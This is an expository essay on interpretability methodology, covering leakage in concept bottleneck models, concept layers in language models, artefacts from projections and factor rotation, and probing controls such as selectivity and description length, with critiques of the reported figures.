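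Rounding the concept predictions tends to lower accuracy on real tasks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced the loss to two causes. A model that predicts each concept separately can't represent that fur and scales, for example, exclude each other, so the researchers made each prediction depend on the earlier ones. The list of concepts may also omit something the answer requires, so they added a side channel of unlabelled yes/no variables.

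The linked predictions were tested on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The rounded model named the species correctly in 81.7 per cent of photographs, against 82.7 per cent for the best model that passed on probabilities. It got all 112 concepts right in 81.4 per cent of photographs, against 47.9 per cent for the other model.

One jointly trained model named 82.1 per cent of the species but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 per cent of photographs. This could happen without leakage. A model that was 94 per cent accurate on each concept, with independent errors, would also get them all right about 0.1 per cent of the time, and could still recognise many birds. Havasi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that only leakage could explain such results. Better evidence of leakage is that the joint models got worse at naming the species as the researchers replaced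 predicted concepts with true ones, just as in the restaurant example.

A side channel replaces leakage with an explicit second path for information. The user can at least turn this path off or estimate how much the model depends on it. To estimate this dependence, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), the share of the available information about the answer y that the concepts c contain.

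The "minimal" models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learn to predict each concept from its coordinate, as ordinary bottleneck models do, but they also learn to predict the coordinate from the concept. In the restaurant example, the coordinate can be 0.9 or 0.7 when the concept is "yes", so the best guess from the concept alone is 0.8, which is always off by 0.1. Penalising that error pushes the two values together, which removes the extra information.

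### A defence of leakage

Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having. One example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. An extra loss trained it to give the right answer when true concepts replaced the predicted ones, which encourages f to use the concepts. Its species accuracy was 73.3 per cent, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. It also kept improving when a user supplied true concepts.

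The 500 units are a complement in the sense used here, so the example illustrates a second route more than a leak inside a concept. It also shows that models with similar concept scores can differ widely in task accuracy. The model with the extra units was 26 points more accurate at the task than the one without, but its average concept AUC was 93.65 per cent, compared with 93.90 per cent for the other.

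Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the two models use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in one model matched the five largest in the other, and two runs of the stricter model matched about as well, at 4.45. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and some difference between the models must account for the extra 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts explain such a model only partially, and replies that a stricter model with the same 22 concepts would explain no more and predict worse. This is a good reason to build the leaky model, but it doesn't justify telling a user that the model's answers follow from the 22 concepts.

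### Measuring leakage

Recent measures compare the information in a learned concept with the information in its true value. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept labelled "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team and so helps a model predict that someone is male. The paper's score starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer, where accurate prediction most strongly suggests extra information. The score is zero if the learned concepts never predict the answer better than the true ones.

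*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two measures of leakage to four architectures, with one training run each. The first measures extra information about the answer, and the second measures extra information about other concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and 0.0124. An architecture called ECBM had the lowest scores, 0.0017 and 0.0000, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not have helped it predict the answer. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that the model uses its concepts.

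### Concept layers in language models

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs, has a concept layer just before the final layer that scores each possible next word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they trained it on more than 33,000 named concepts, which a separate model had labelled automatically. The concept layer splits each activation h into three parts:

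h = k + u + ε

k is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by how active its concept is. u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

Because ε is defined as h − k − u, the parts add up to h whatever directions one chooses. Random directions would give an equally exact split, with a larger remainder. This exact sum is therefore not evidence that the model computes with its concepts. It is more useful to measure how much each part contributes.

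Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts' share is 0.876. If K, U and R are the contributions of the three parts to a word's score, the share is

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

averaged over predictions. This combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts that a person could read. It also counts contributions that cancel. If K is 5, U is −5 and R is 1, the share is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the concepts add nothing to the score overall.

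The model's concept loss on new text is 0.002, which is hard to interpret without a baseline because almost every concept is absent from any one passage. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study of the model, puts the number of concepts at 33,732. If each passage contained ten of them and all were equally common, a model that ignored the text and always output the average frequency would have a loss of about 0.0027. The true number per passage may be different, which would change this baseline.

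The labels for this test also come from the same automatic annotator as the training labels, so a low loss shows that the model's predictions match the annotator's labels, but it doesn't show that a concept's activation carries nothing else. The loss counts a concept as found if it is active at any one of the hidden words that the model has to fill in. The choice of word, like the choice between 0.9 and 0.7, could therefore carry extra information while raising the loss little or not at all.

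Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. They point out that one could correctly predict the effect of changing the variable and still have the wrong name for it. None of their four metrics would detect the gender information. To limit such leakage, they often gave the final layer the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, though less often as training went on.

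One of the metrics checks for overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, but only linear overlap. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that removing correlations between concept coordinates didn't stop information about one concept from appearing in another. Madsen and colleagues reply that linear independence is what matters when a linear layer follows. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide up a word's score, but u could still contain a second copy of a named concept.

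Their evidence about the concepts' names is better. They listed the words that each concept's direction promotes most and had a language model rate how well these matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No part of the loss directly rewarded this match, so the test could easily have failed. But it tests only the direction, and a concept whose direction matches its name could still become active for the wrong reasons.

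### A code with eight positions

Another entrant in BlueDot's competition imposed a code that has both faults to a small degree. The network reserved eight of the layer's 64 coordinates for whether the text mentions a country. Three other features (whether the text is a question, mentions a number or mentions a colour) have eight combinations, and each combination selects a different one of these coordinates to hold the answer. A partner coordinate holds the opposite value, and the others stay neutral. The network can therefore store the mention of a country in different coordinates for different sentences.

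The selected position held the right value for 99.0 per cent of test sentences. The network also depended on the code. Rewriting the selected pair flipped the country answer 94.5 per cent of the time, and setting all eight positions to neutral reduced accuracy to 50.3 per cent.

But rewriting a random wrong pair still flipped the answer 28.7 per cent of the time, which would almost never happen if the later layers followed the code exactly. They probably give some weight to every pair, which does no harm on ordinary text because the wrong pairs are neutral. The edit also makes two pairs active at once, which ordinary text should rarely do, so the 28.7 per cent may partly reflect unreliable behaviour in an unfamiliar state. In either case, "the later layers read the selected pair" is only roughly true, which the 99.0 per cent result did not show.

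The eight positions also held part of the body-part feature, which the entrant had not meant to put there. A nonlinear probe on the other 56 coordinates scored 0.666 for country, so they still held a faint, readable copy of it. The network evidently made little use of that copy, since accuracy fell to chance once the eight positions were neutral.

### Testing for each fault

A researcher can test whether a network relies on a redundant copy by ablating the imposed coordinates, as Hoang did, and checking whether the network still answers correctly. She can also keep the imposed coordinates fixed and replace the complement with the one from an input with the opposite label. If the answer changes, the complement affects it without going through the imposed coordinates.

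A probe on the complement takes less work, but its failure shows only that one kind of probe could not find the feature from a certain number of examples. Linear probes, for instance, missed country in BlueDot's own network. The failure is even weaker evidence if the designer trained the network to defeat that kind of probe. The probe would then almost surely fail even if a copy of the feature remained in some other form, so its failure is circular evidence that no copy exists.

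A variable could also be encoded as the exclusive-or of two bits, one in the imposed coordinates and the other in the complement. Probing either part alone would then not detect it.

To test for leakage, the researcher can compare the learned concept with its true value, as Margeloiu and colleagues did, or include a concept that is irrelevant to the task, as Mahinpei and colleagues did. These comparisons show that extra information is available to the later layers. To see whether a trained network uses it, she can change a concept's output without changing its rounded value, for example from 0.9 to 0.7.

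A change in the answer isn't always leakage, because a probability also expresses legitimate doubt. If a model becomes less sure that an X-ray shows bone spurs, it should predict slightly milder arthritis. But if the predicted arthritis gets worse, or jumps by several grades, the probability is carrying information about something other than bone spurs.

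## Projections and plots that return the shape they look for

A researcher can ablate or swap reserved coordinates only if she knows where they are. Most networks have no reserved coordinates, so she has to choose which two or three directions of a 64-dimensional space to plot. If she chooses them using the labels or the expected shape, the choice itself can produce the structure in the plot. Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1960s, when they used factor analysis to work out which abilities make up intelligence.

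### Rotating factors towards a target

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved factors. For example, if people who do well on vocabulary tests also do well on reading tests, a "verbal" factor might explain the correlation. When the factors are uncorrelated, a test's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. If Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, then the correlations between different tests are approximately the off-diagonal entries of ΛΛᵀ.

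The data don't fix the axes, for much the same reason that unlabelled images can't separate size from colour. If T is a rotation, then

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

so every rotation reproduces the correlations equally well. Procrustes rotation settles the matter with a target B, a table of the loadings that a theory predicts, usually ones and zeros. It picks the T that minimises ‖ΛT − B‖², the total squared difference between the rotated loadings and the target. The name comes from the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed.

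Suppose two tests have loadings (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7). They share no factor, and their correlation is zero. A researcher whose theory puts both tests on factor A sets the target to (1, 0) for each. The best rotation turns the axes by 45 degrees, and both tests now load 0.49 on factor A. Psychologists usually count loadings of 0.30 or more when interpreting a factor, so the theory appears to have succeeded even though the tests are unrelated. The only sign of a problem is on the other axis, where the tests load 0.49 and −0.49 although the target has zeros.

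### Guilford's abilities and random theories

The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed that intelligence consists of 120 separate abilities, each combining one of five operations (such as memory), one of four kinds of content (such as symbols) and one of six products (such as classes). *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Selected Factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (Butler, 1990) recounts how Guilford's project tested this model in about 40 analyses between 1949 and 1969. The researchers first rotated the axes graphically, but struggled to get meaningful factors that replicated. Later they rotated the axes towards the factors the model predicted.

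John Horn, described as a pioneer in multivariate methods by McArdle and Hofer (2014) in *Fighting for Intelligence*, attacked this practice. In 1967 he showed that randomly generated data could yield interpretable factors. In 1973 Horn and Knapp found that randomly generated theories received support comparable to that for Guilford's model. They objected that each investigator could write a different target and get a different result, so the match to Guilford's target was no reason to prefer his theory. They also wanted researchers to report what proportion of the predicted loadings appeared, and how many large loadings appeared where the theory predicted none. The second count would have included the 0.49 and −0.49 in the example above.

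This suggests a control for any method that fits data to a target. The researcher uses the same method to fit the real data to arbitrary targets, or random data to the real target, and checks whether the real data fit the real target clearly better.

Ramsey (1978), in *Factor Analysis of the WAIS and Twenty French-Kit Reference Tests*, compared the loadings from a rotation toward a chosen target with those expected from random data. Ramsey gave 20 tests of known abilities to 114 students, nearly all of whom also took the 11-part Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Earlier researchers had found anything from two to about eleven factors in the Wechsler scale, and all seemed able to confirm their own theories. Ramsey extracted ten factors and rotated them toward a target that assigned two tests to most factors. The 20 targeted loadings averaged 0.677. Ramsey estimated from simulations published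 by Humphreys and colleagues in 1969 that random data would give an average of 0.397.

The random figure is above 0.30, so by the usual rule a researcher with ten factors and purely random scores could expect to "identify" most of what the theory predicted. Ramsey's real loadings were much higher, and the difference was statistically significant (t = 5.26), so the rotation alone can't explain the result.

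The comparison slightly favors the real data. Ramsey left the two tests of induction out of the target after seeing that they correlated at only 0.254, and they loaded 0.34 and 0.05 on the induction factor. Adding them back at those values lowers the average to about 0.63, which is still far above 0.397. Ramsey's other check, on whether the factors were reliable, is weaker. Ramsey split the students into two groups and compared the factors from each, but first rotated both groups' solutions to match the solution for all the students. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the common target.

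Guilford kept the model and later enlarged it to 180 abilities, though by 1981 he no longer insisted that the factors be uncorrelated. Other researchers moved to confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes most loadings at zero in advance and checks whether the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations. A wrong theory can fail this test, but it can't fail that way when factors are rotated toward a target, because every rotation fits the correlations equally well. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) applied confirmatory factor analysis to seven of Guilford's data sets. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the one alternative tested.

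A 1987 reanalysis that Butler describes compared rival models, including a randomly generated one, and concluded that eleven of Guilford's abilities could be distinguished. But Butler's own analysis of three data sets supported four different models, one of which includes a general factor of intelligence, which Guilford's theory was meant to do without. So Guilford's abilities are probably not just products of rotation, but Horn and Knapp were right that the evidence for them did not favor his theory over others.

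Procrustes rotation is still in use. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, a reply to a 2026 paper, recommends it for comparing the personality of different groups of chimpanzees. It measures the match with a congruence coefficient, counting 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality. But the match that random numbers can reach depends on the size of the problem. A rotation of two factors has one angle to adjust, while a rotation of ten has 45, so a coefficient of 0.9 is stronger evidence of similarity with two factors than with ten.

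### Drawing a picture with 64 sentences

A learned projection of a network's activations has even more freedom than a rotation. Just as a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 64 sentences in a layer with 64 coordinates, a projection can place each of those sentences xᵢ on any chosen point tᵢ of a flat plot. The researcher only needs weights W and an offset b such that

Wxᵢ + b = tᵢ

for every sentence. For each axis of the plot, that is 64 equations in 65 unknowns, so an exact solution almost always exists. The chosen points can form a ring, a helix seen from the side or the researcher's initials.

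With more sentences the trick works less well. If the targets have nothing to do with the activations, a linear projection fitted to n sentences in d dimensions will still account for about d/(n − 1) of the variance in the targets. With 640 sentences and 64 coordinates that is 10 per cent, enough for a faint tendency but not for a clean ring. New sentences expose the trick completely, because they scatter when projected with the same W. (A ring that the designer trained into the weights would survive this check, which only shows that the projection did not draw the ring.)

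A researcher can also supply the structure without fitting anything, by looking through many plots and publishing one. A layer with 64 coordinates has 2,016 pairs to plot. She can apply the random-target control here too by shuffling the labels, searching all 2,016 plots again and seeing how good the best one looks.

Even a sound learned projection can distort the shape, because its two axes need not be perpendicular or have the same scale. An ellipse in the activations may therefore appear as a circle. Distances in the plot are unreliable until the researcher replaces the axes with perpendicular ones of equal length.

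### What unsupervised plots distort

Principal component analysis can't fit a plot to the labels, but it can produce shapes that the data lack. If a point takes thousands of independent random steps in a space with very many dimensions, its path has no overall shape. Yet the first principal component of the path follows half a cosine wave from start to finish, and the second follows a full one. Together they account for about 76 per cent of the variance. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

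Activations for years, temperatures or positions in a text can also form a smooth arch in the first two components. One would expect this simply because neighbouring items have similar activations and distant ones do not, so the arch doesn't show that the network computes with it. Goodfire's demonstration with the simulated car is more convincing because Goodfire also moved activations along the curve and observed the predicted image.

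Maps such as t-SNE and UMAP aim to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. t-SNE first turns the distances between activations into probabilities pᵢⱼ that i and j are neighbours. It then moves points around a flat map, where the corresponding probabilities are qᵢⱼ, to minimise

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Pairs that are far apart have a pᵢⱼ close to zero and contribute little to this sum, so the distance between two clusters on the map is unreliable. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because t-SNE widens or narrows the neighbourhood around each point until every point has roughly the same number of neighbours, which makes tight and loose clusters look alike. UMAP works from a graph of nearest neighbours and also adjusts to local density, so it has similar faults.

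A flat map of a sphere's surface has to tear it somewhere or put distant parts together. t-SNE might draw two concentric shells as separate clusters, hiding that one surrounds the other. t-SNE and UMAP both have settings for the number of neighbours, and their results vary with the random start, so a researcher who tries a dozen maps can pick the one with the expected shape. UMAP can also take the labels as an input and pull examples with the same label together. Separate clusters in such a map are circular evidence that the network separates the classes.

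### Geometry that high dimensions supply for nothing

Some geometric findings hold for almost any vectors in a high-dimensional space, so they need no careful choice of projection. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that two reported findings about concepts in language models are trivially true in high dimensions and appear even where they should not. The first is that a category and its subcategories, such as "animal" and "bird", have perpendicular directions in a certain sense. The second is that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon.

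Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular when d is large, because the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016, which puts the angle within about one degree of a right angle. The claim about hierarchies instead compares the vector for "animal" with the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal". A similar calculation applies if the vector for a category is the average of the vectors for its words.

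Give every word a random vector of length 1. Let a be the average over 100 words called "animals", and b the average over 20 of those words called "birds". Vectors of different words have products near zero, so only the matching pairs count:

a · b ≈ 20 / (100 × 20) = 1/100

a · a ≈ 100 / (100 × 100) = 1/100

So a · (b − a) ≈ 0, and the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to "animal". The calculation would give the same result for any list of words and any part of that list, whether or not the words were animals.

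Polytopes are even easier to find. Three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In general, up to d + 1 points in d dimensions are the corners of a simplex, unless one of them happens to lie on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the others. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" form a tetrahedron, but so would the vectors for unrelated words such as "mammal", "Tuesday", "gravel" and "of".

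A language model may well store a hierarchy of concepts, but the right angles aren't evidence that it does, because they would appear either way. It would be better to test whether real categories are closer to perpendicular than random lists of the same sizes, or whether the polytopes have some property that polytopes built from arbitrary words lack.

### Two accounts of the puzzle network

Two entrants used different projections on the network BlueDot supplied for its puzzle and described the geometry of country differently. Pereverzev placed country on a single axis, while the entrant who designed the eight-position code placed it in a plane.

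Pereverzev first ruled out that country was just a combination of two other features. He tried "and", "or" and exclusive-or on each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features, and the best of these 63 combinations matched country 51.2 per cent of the time. He then fitted a quadratic score, xᵀAx plus linear terms, to the first eight principal components, and got an AUC of 0.973. The eigenvalues of A give the curvature of that score along different axes. One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as the next, and its axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

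That axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction a linear probe had learned for food. So Pereverzev squared the projection onto the food direction, which predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. On this account, the sign of the projection encodes food and its size encodes country. Texts that mention a country lie in a slab around zero, with the other texts on either side.

The food direction came from food labels, so Pereverzev could not have fitted it to country. He picked it from seven directions because it resembled an axis he had fitted to country, but this hardly matters because, with 1,500 texts, the best of seven irrelevant directions would almost never score above 0.55. So the projection did not create the structure. But Pereverzev read the activations without editing them, so the score doesn't show that the network uses the size of the projection.

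The other entrant trained a probe that compressed the 64 coordinates into k dimensions before predicting country. With k = 2 it reached an accuracy of 0.973, about the same as a probe on all 64 coordinates (0.967). When the plane was plotted with perpendicular axes, country texts formed four small clumps near the centre and the rest lay farther out. The direction from the centre predicted food with an accuracy of 0.983 and sentiment with an accuracy of 0.980.

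The objection to Procrustes rotation also applied to this plane, because the entrant had trained several probes on the country labels and kept the plane from the most accurate one. Country might have been easy to decode from that plane even if the network did not read it from there.

So the entrant looked for the plane the network itself uses, without labels or another probe. For each text, the gradient of the country output is the direction in the 64-dimensional space in which a small step would change that output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3 per cent of the variation in the gradients, whereas every gradient would lie along one line if the later layers used a single straight direction. The overlap between this plane and the probe's was 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. The less accurate probes had overlaps of around 0.33.

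An overlap of 0.757 is well above chance, but it isn't a close match. The chance value equals √(2/64), which suggests the measure is a root mean square cosine. If so, the two planes are typically about 41 degrees apart.

The edits are stronger evidence, and they give good reason to think the network uses distance from the centre of the probe's plane. The entrant moved texts towards or away from that centre without changing their direction or the other 62 dimensions. Moving texts without a country inwards flipped the network's answer 82.1 per cent of the time, and moving country texts outwards flipped it 99.2 per cent of the time. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of cases.

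Finally, the entrant replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position. Country accuracy fell to 0.501, and the entrant concluded that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane. That conclusion is slightly too strong. The average position is probably near the centre, where the network predicts "country", so it may have predicted "country" for every text. Half the texts mention a country, so accuracy would then be 50 per cent even if the outputs still ranked the texts well. An AUC would have shown whether they did.

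Flattening the plane lowered accuracy on the other features by at most about two percentage points, even though food and sentiment had been readable from the direction in that plane with 98 per cent accuracy. The network evidently has other copies of both and hardly depends on this one. The distance and the angle therefore look equally convincing in the plot, although the network depends on the distance and can do without the angle.

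### Whether the accounts conflict

The slab and the dartboard are compatible descriptions of where country can be read. Suppose the country texts lie at (±1, ±1) and the others at (±3, ±3), with food on the horizontal axis. The groups differ both in distance from the centre (1.4 against 4.2) and in the size of the horizontal coordinate (1 against 3). The slab is the dartboard projected onto the horizontal axis. It separates the groups because the outer texts gather in a few directions and none lies directly above or below the centre.

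One of Pereverzev's results seems to conflict with the dartboard, in which one class surrounds the other, but does not rule it out. He assigned each text to the class whose average activation was nearer, got an accuracy of 0.495, and concluded that the country texts have no single centre. But the boundary between two averages is flat, so this was another linear classifier. It had to fail on a dartboard, because both classes have nearly the same average.

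The accounts differ about what the network computes. At the point (0, 4), the horizontal coordinate is zero, so the slab predicts "country" while the dartboard predicts "no country". Ordinary texts can't be used to test this because none of their activations fall there. The entrant who found the plane placed activations all over it, and the network answered "country" only inside an ellipse, not along the endless strip that a slab would have given.

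The ellipse also shows that distance from the centre is not quite the right measure. Classifying texts by that distance was 94.8 per cent accurate, no better than the entrant's one-dimensional probe, which scored 94.7. The probe that could draw any boundary in the plane did better than both. Pereverzev's eigenvalues also suggest an ellipse, since they show curvature of the same sign but unequal size along two axes. Each entrant described a simplified version of this region, because a slab is an ellipse stretched without limit and a circle is an ellipse that isn't stretched at all.

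The next layer shows how the network gets this shape. Each of its 16 most important units for country becomes active beyond a line across the plane, and the units face outwards in different directions. Two such units facing opposite ways would together compute |x|, the size of a projection, as Pereverzev's account requires. Units spread evenly in all directions would add up to roughly the distance from the centre. The real units are spread unevenly, so the boundary is an ellipse.

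This entrant also found a linear copy of country just before the layer's ReLU. The copy was in 53 units whose values were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those units was 98.1 per cent accurate. The ReLU erases that copy, leaving only the dartboard. This happens at exactly the layer BlueDot told entrants to examine, which is suspicious. The entrant suspects that BlueDot trained the network against a linear probe there, which would have rewarded a network for keeping its linear copy where the ReLU would delete it.

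## Control tasks, selectivity and untrained networks: what they rule out

A flexible projection can show a shape that the activations lack. Similarly, a flexible probe can memorise which label goes with which input, in which case its accuracy mostly reflects the probe rather than the network. The two standard checks for this are to train the same probe on random labels or on the activations of a network with random weights. Both checks catch real faults, but a structure that a designer imposed through training will usually pass them whether or not the network uses it.

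### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language network from 2018 that gives each word an activation that depends on the rest of the sentence. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from these activations, choosing among 45 labels, with about 97 per cent accuracy. But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that could identify the word "pizza" from its activation could memorise that "pizza" is a noun, even if ELMo had no representation of nouns.

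A control task measures how much a probe can achieve in this way:

1. Draw one of the 45 labels at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary, so that "pizza" might become a past-tense verb.
2. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, on the same activations, to predict the random labels.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract.

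selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Grammar doesn't help predict the random labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can still do well on new sentences because most of their words also occurred in training.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
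| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on the real task. But the largest could also learn arbitrary labels for nearly 93 per cent of words, so memorisation might account for most of its success. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points and made it much worse at memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help.

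Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, the probe had to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on real grammar and 93.0 per cent on the arbitrary rules.

### Why an imposed sphere would pass

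Selectivity tests whether the probe could have memorised its answers. It doesn't test where a structure came from or whether later layers use it, as the sphere that Hoang imposed on the country feature shows. The control scores below are inferred from the geometry, not measured in an experiment.

Whole texts rarely repeat, so the random labels must depend on something that recurs, such as a text's first word. For example, texts that begin with "My" might be labelled yes and texts that begin with "The" labelled no. Hoang's geometry probe computes only a text's distance from the centre, which depends on whether the text mentions a country. The distances of the two groups would therefore overlap almost completely, and the control AUC would be about 0.5. Fitting a threshold to the random labels would hardly help. With an independent random label for each of 1,000 texts, the best threshold classifies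 only about 53 per cent correctly, even on the texts used to choose it.

Selectivity, measured in AUC, would then be about 0.50 for the sphere at both the third stage of training, when the later layers barely responded to it, and the fourth, when they responded strongly. That is as high as selectivity could reasonably be, and it would not distinguish the two stages.

A designer who imposes a simple structure, such as a sphere, makes high selectivity likely. The loss arranges the activations so that one number separates the classes, and a probe that reads one number has almost no capacity to memorise labels. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that the sphere is in the activations and wasn't created by the probe. But it is circular as evidence that the network uses the sphere, because selectivity would almost surely be high even if the network didn't use it.

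### The dispute over information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the reasoning behind selectivity. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a feature T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the feature's entropy, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the feature, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a researcher who chooses a weaker probe for its selectivity gets a worse estimate.

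Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only from information that the representation contains. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn a language.

Their definition has an awkward consequence, which they accept. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They contain no less if different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, therefore holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the plain text does, and so would a copy of BERT with random weights.

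To get a more useful comparison, Pimentel and colleagues degrade the representation instead of randomising the labels. Their control function c replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word and not on its context. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over a standard set of word vectors was positive in only five of eleven languages, and was at most 8.8 per cent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven and at most 12.2 per cent. The estimate for parts of speech in Turkish was −4.2 per cent. A true gain can't be negative, so real probes evidently fall well short of the perfect ones in the theory.

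Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by splitting a probe's loss into three terms:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the best possible predictions p. A low loss can come from a large amount of information or from a well-fitted probe, and Zhu and Rudzicz match these to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. This match works for comparing probes, because either term can make one probe's loss lower than another's. It works less well for a single near-perfect score, because the KL term can't be negative. However well the probe is fitted, its loss can approach zero only if the representation contains nearly all the information about the feature.

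Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, in theory, control tasks and control functions have almost the same error. Their experiments support this less well than the pair suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave correlations about as low.

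Neither side's measure of information would help with an imposed shape. If half of all texts mention a country, a representation that perfectly distinguishes them from the rest contains one bit about that feature, whether it encodes the feature with two concentric shells, a straight line or an exclusive-or. Imposing a sphere changes the form of the information but not necessarily its amount. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, but they do not define ease of extraction.

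### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, a short message is enough.

In the "online" version, Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first batch, the total length is

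L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1 | its activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. A pattern that the probe learns early shortens every later message. Another version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and gave similar results.

Description length can succeed where selectivity fails. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a large probe scored 93.7 per cent on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on random labels. Despite the lower accuracy, the real labels took only 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

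An imposed sphere would do extremely well on description length. Sending random yes/no labels for 1,000 texts takes about 1,000 bits. If distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, the sender can specify one of about 1,000 possible thresholds in ten bits and send almost nothing else. The message is then about a hundred times shorter, whether or not the later layers use the distance. Description length measures how simple the relation between activations and labels is, and the shaping loss is designed to make that relation simple.

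### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, a probe should do about equally well on random labels whichever network supplies the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), using the language model GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights.

They used two ordinary probes and a method they call prompting, which has no separate probe. In prompting, training adjusts a string of artificial input vectors placed before the text, and the model's next-word prediction is the answer.

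| Method | Real labels, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random labels, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real labels, random weights (%) | Random labels, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8, so it appears to be the most prone to memorising. On the random network, it does little better than always guessing the most common label, so it seems to learn very little by itself. The two checks therefore give conflicting results about which method to trust.

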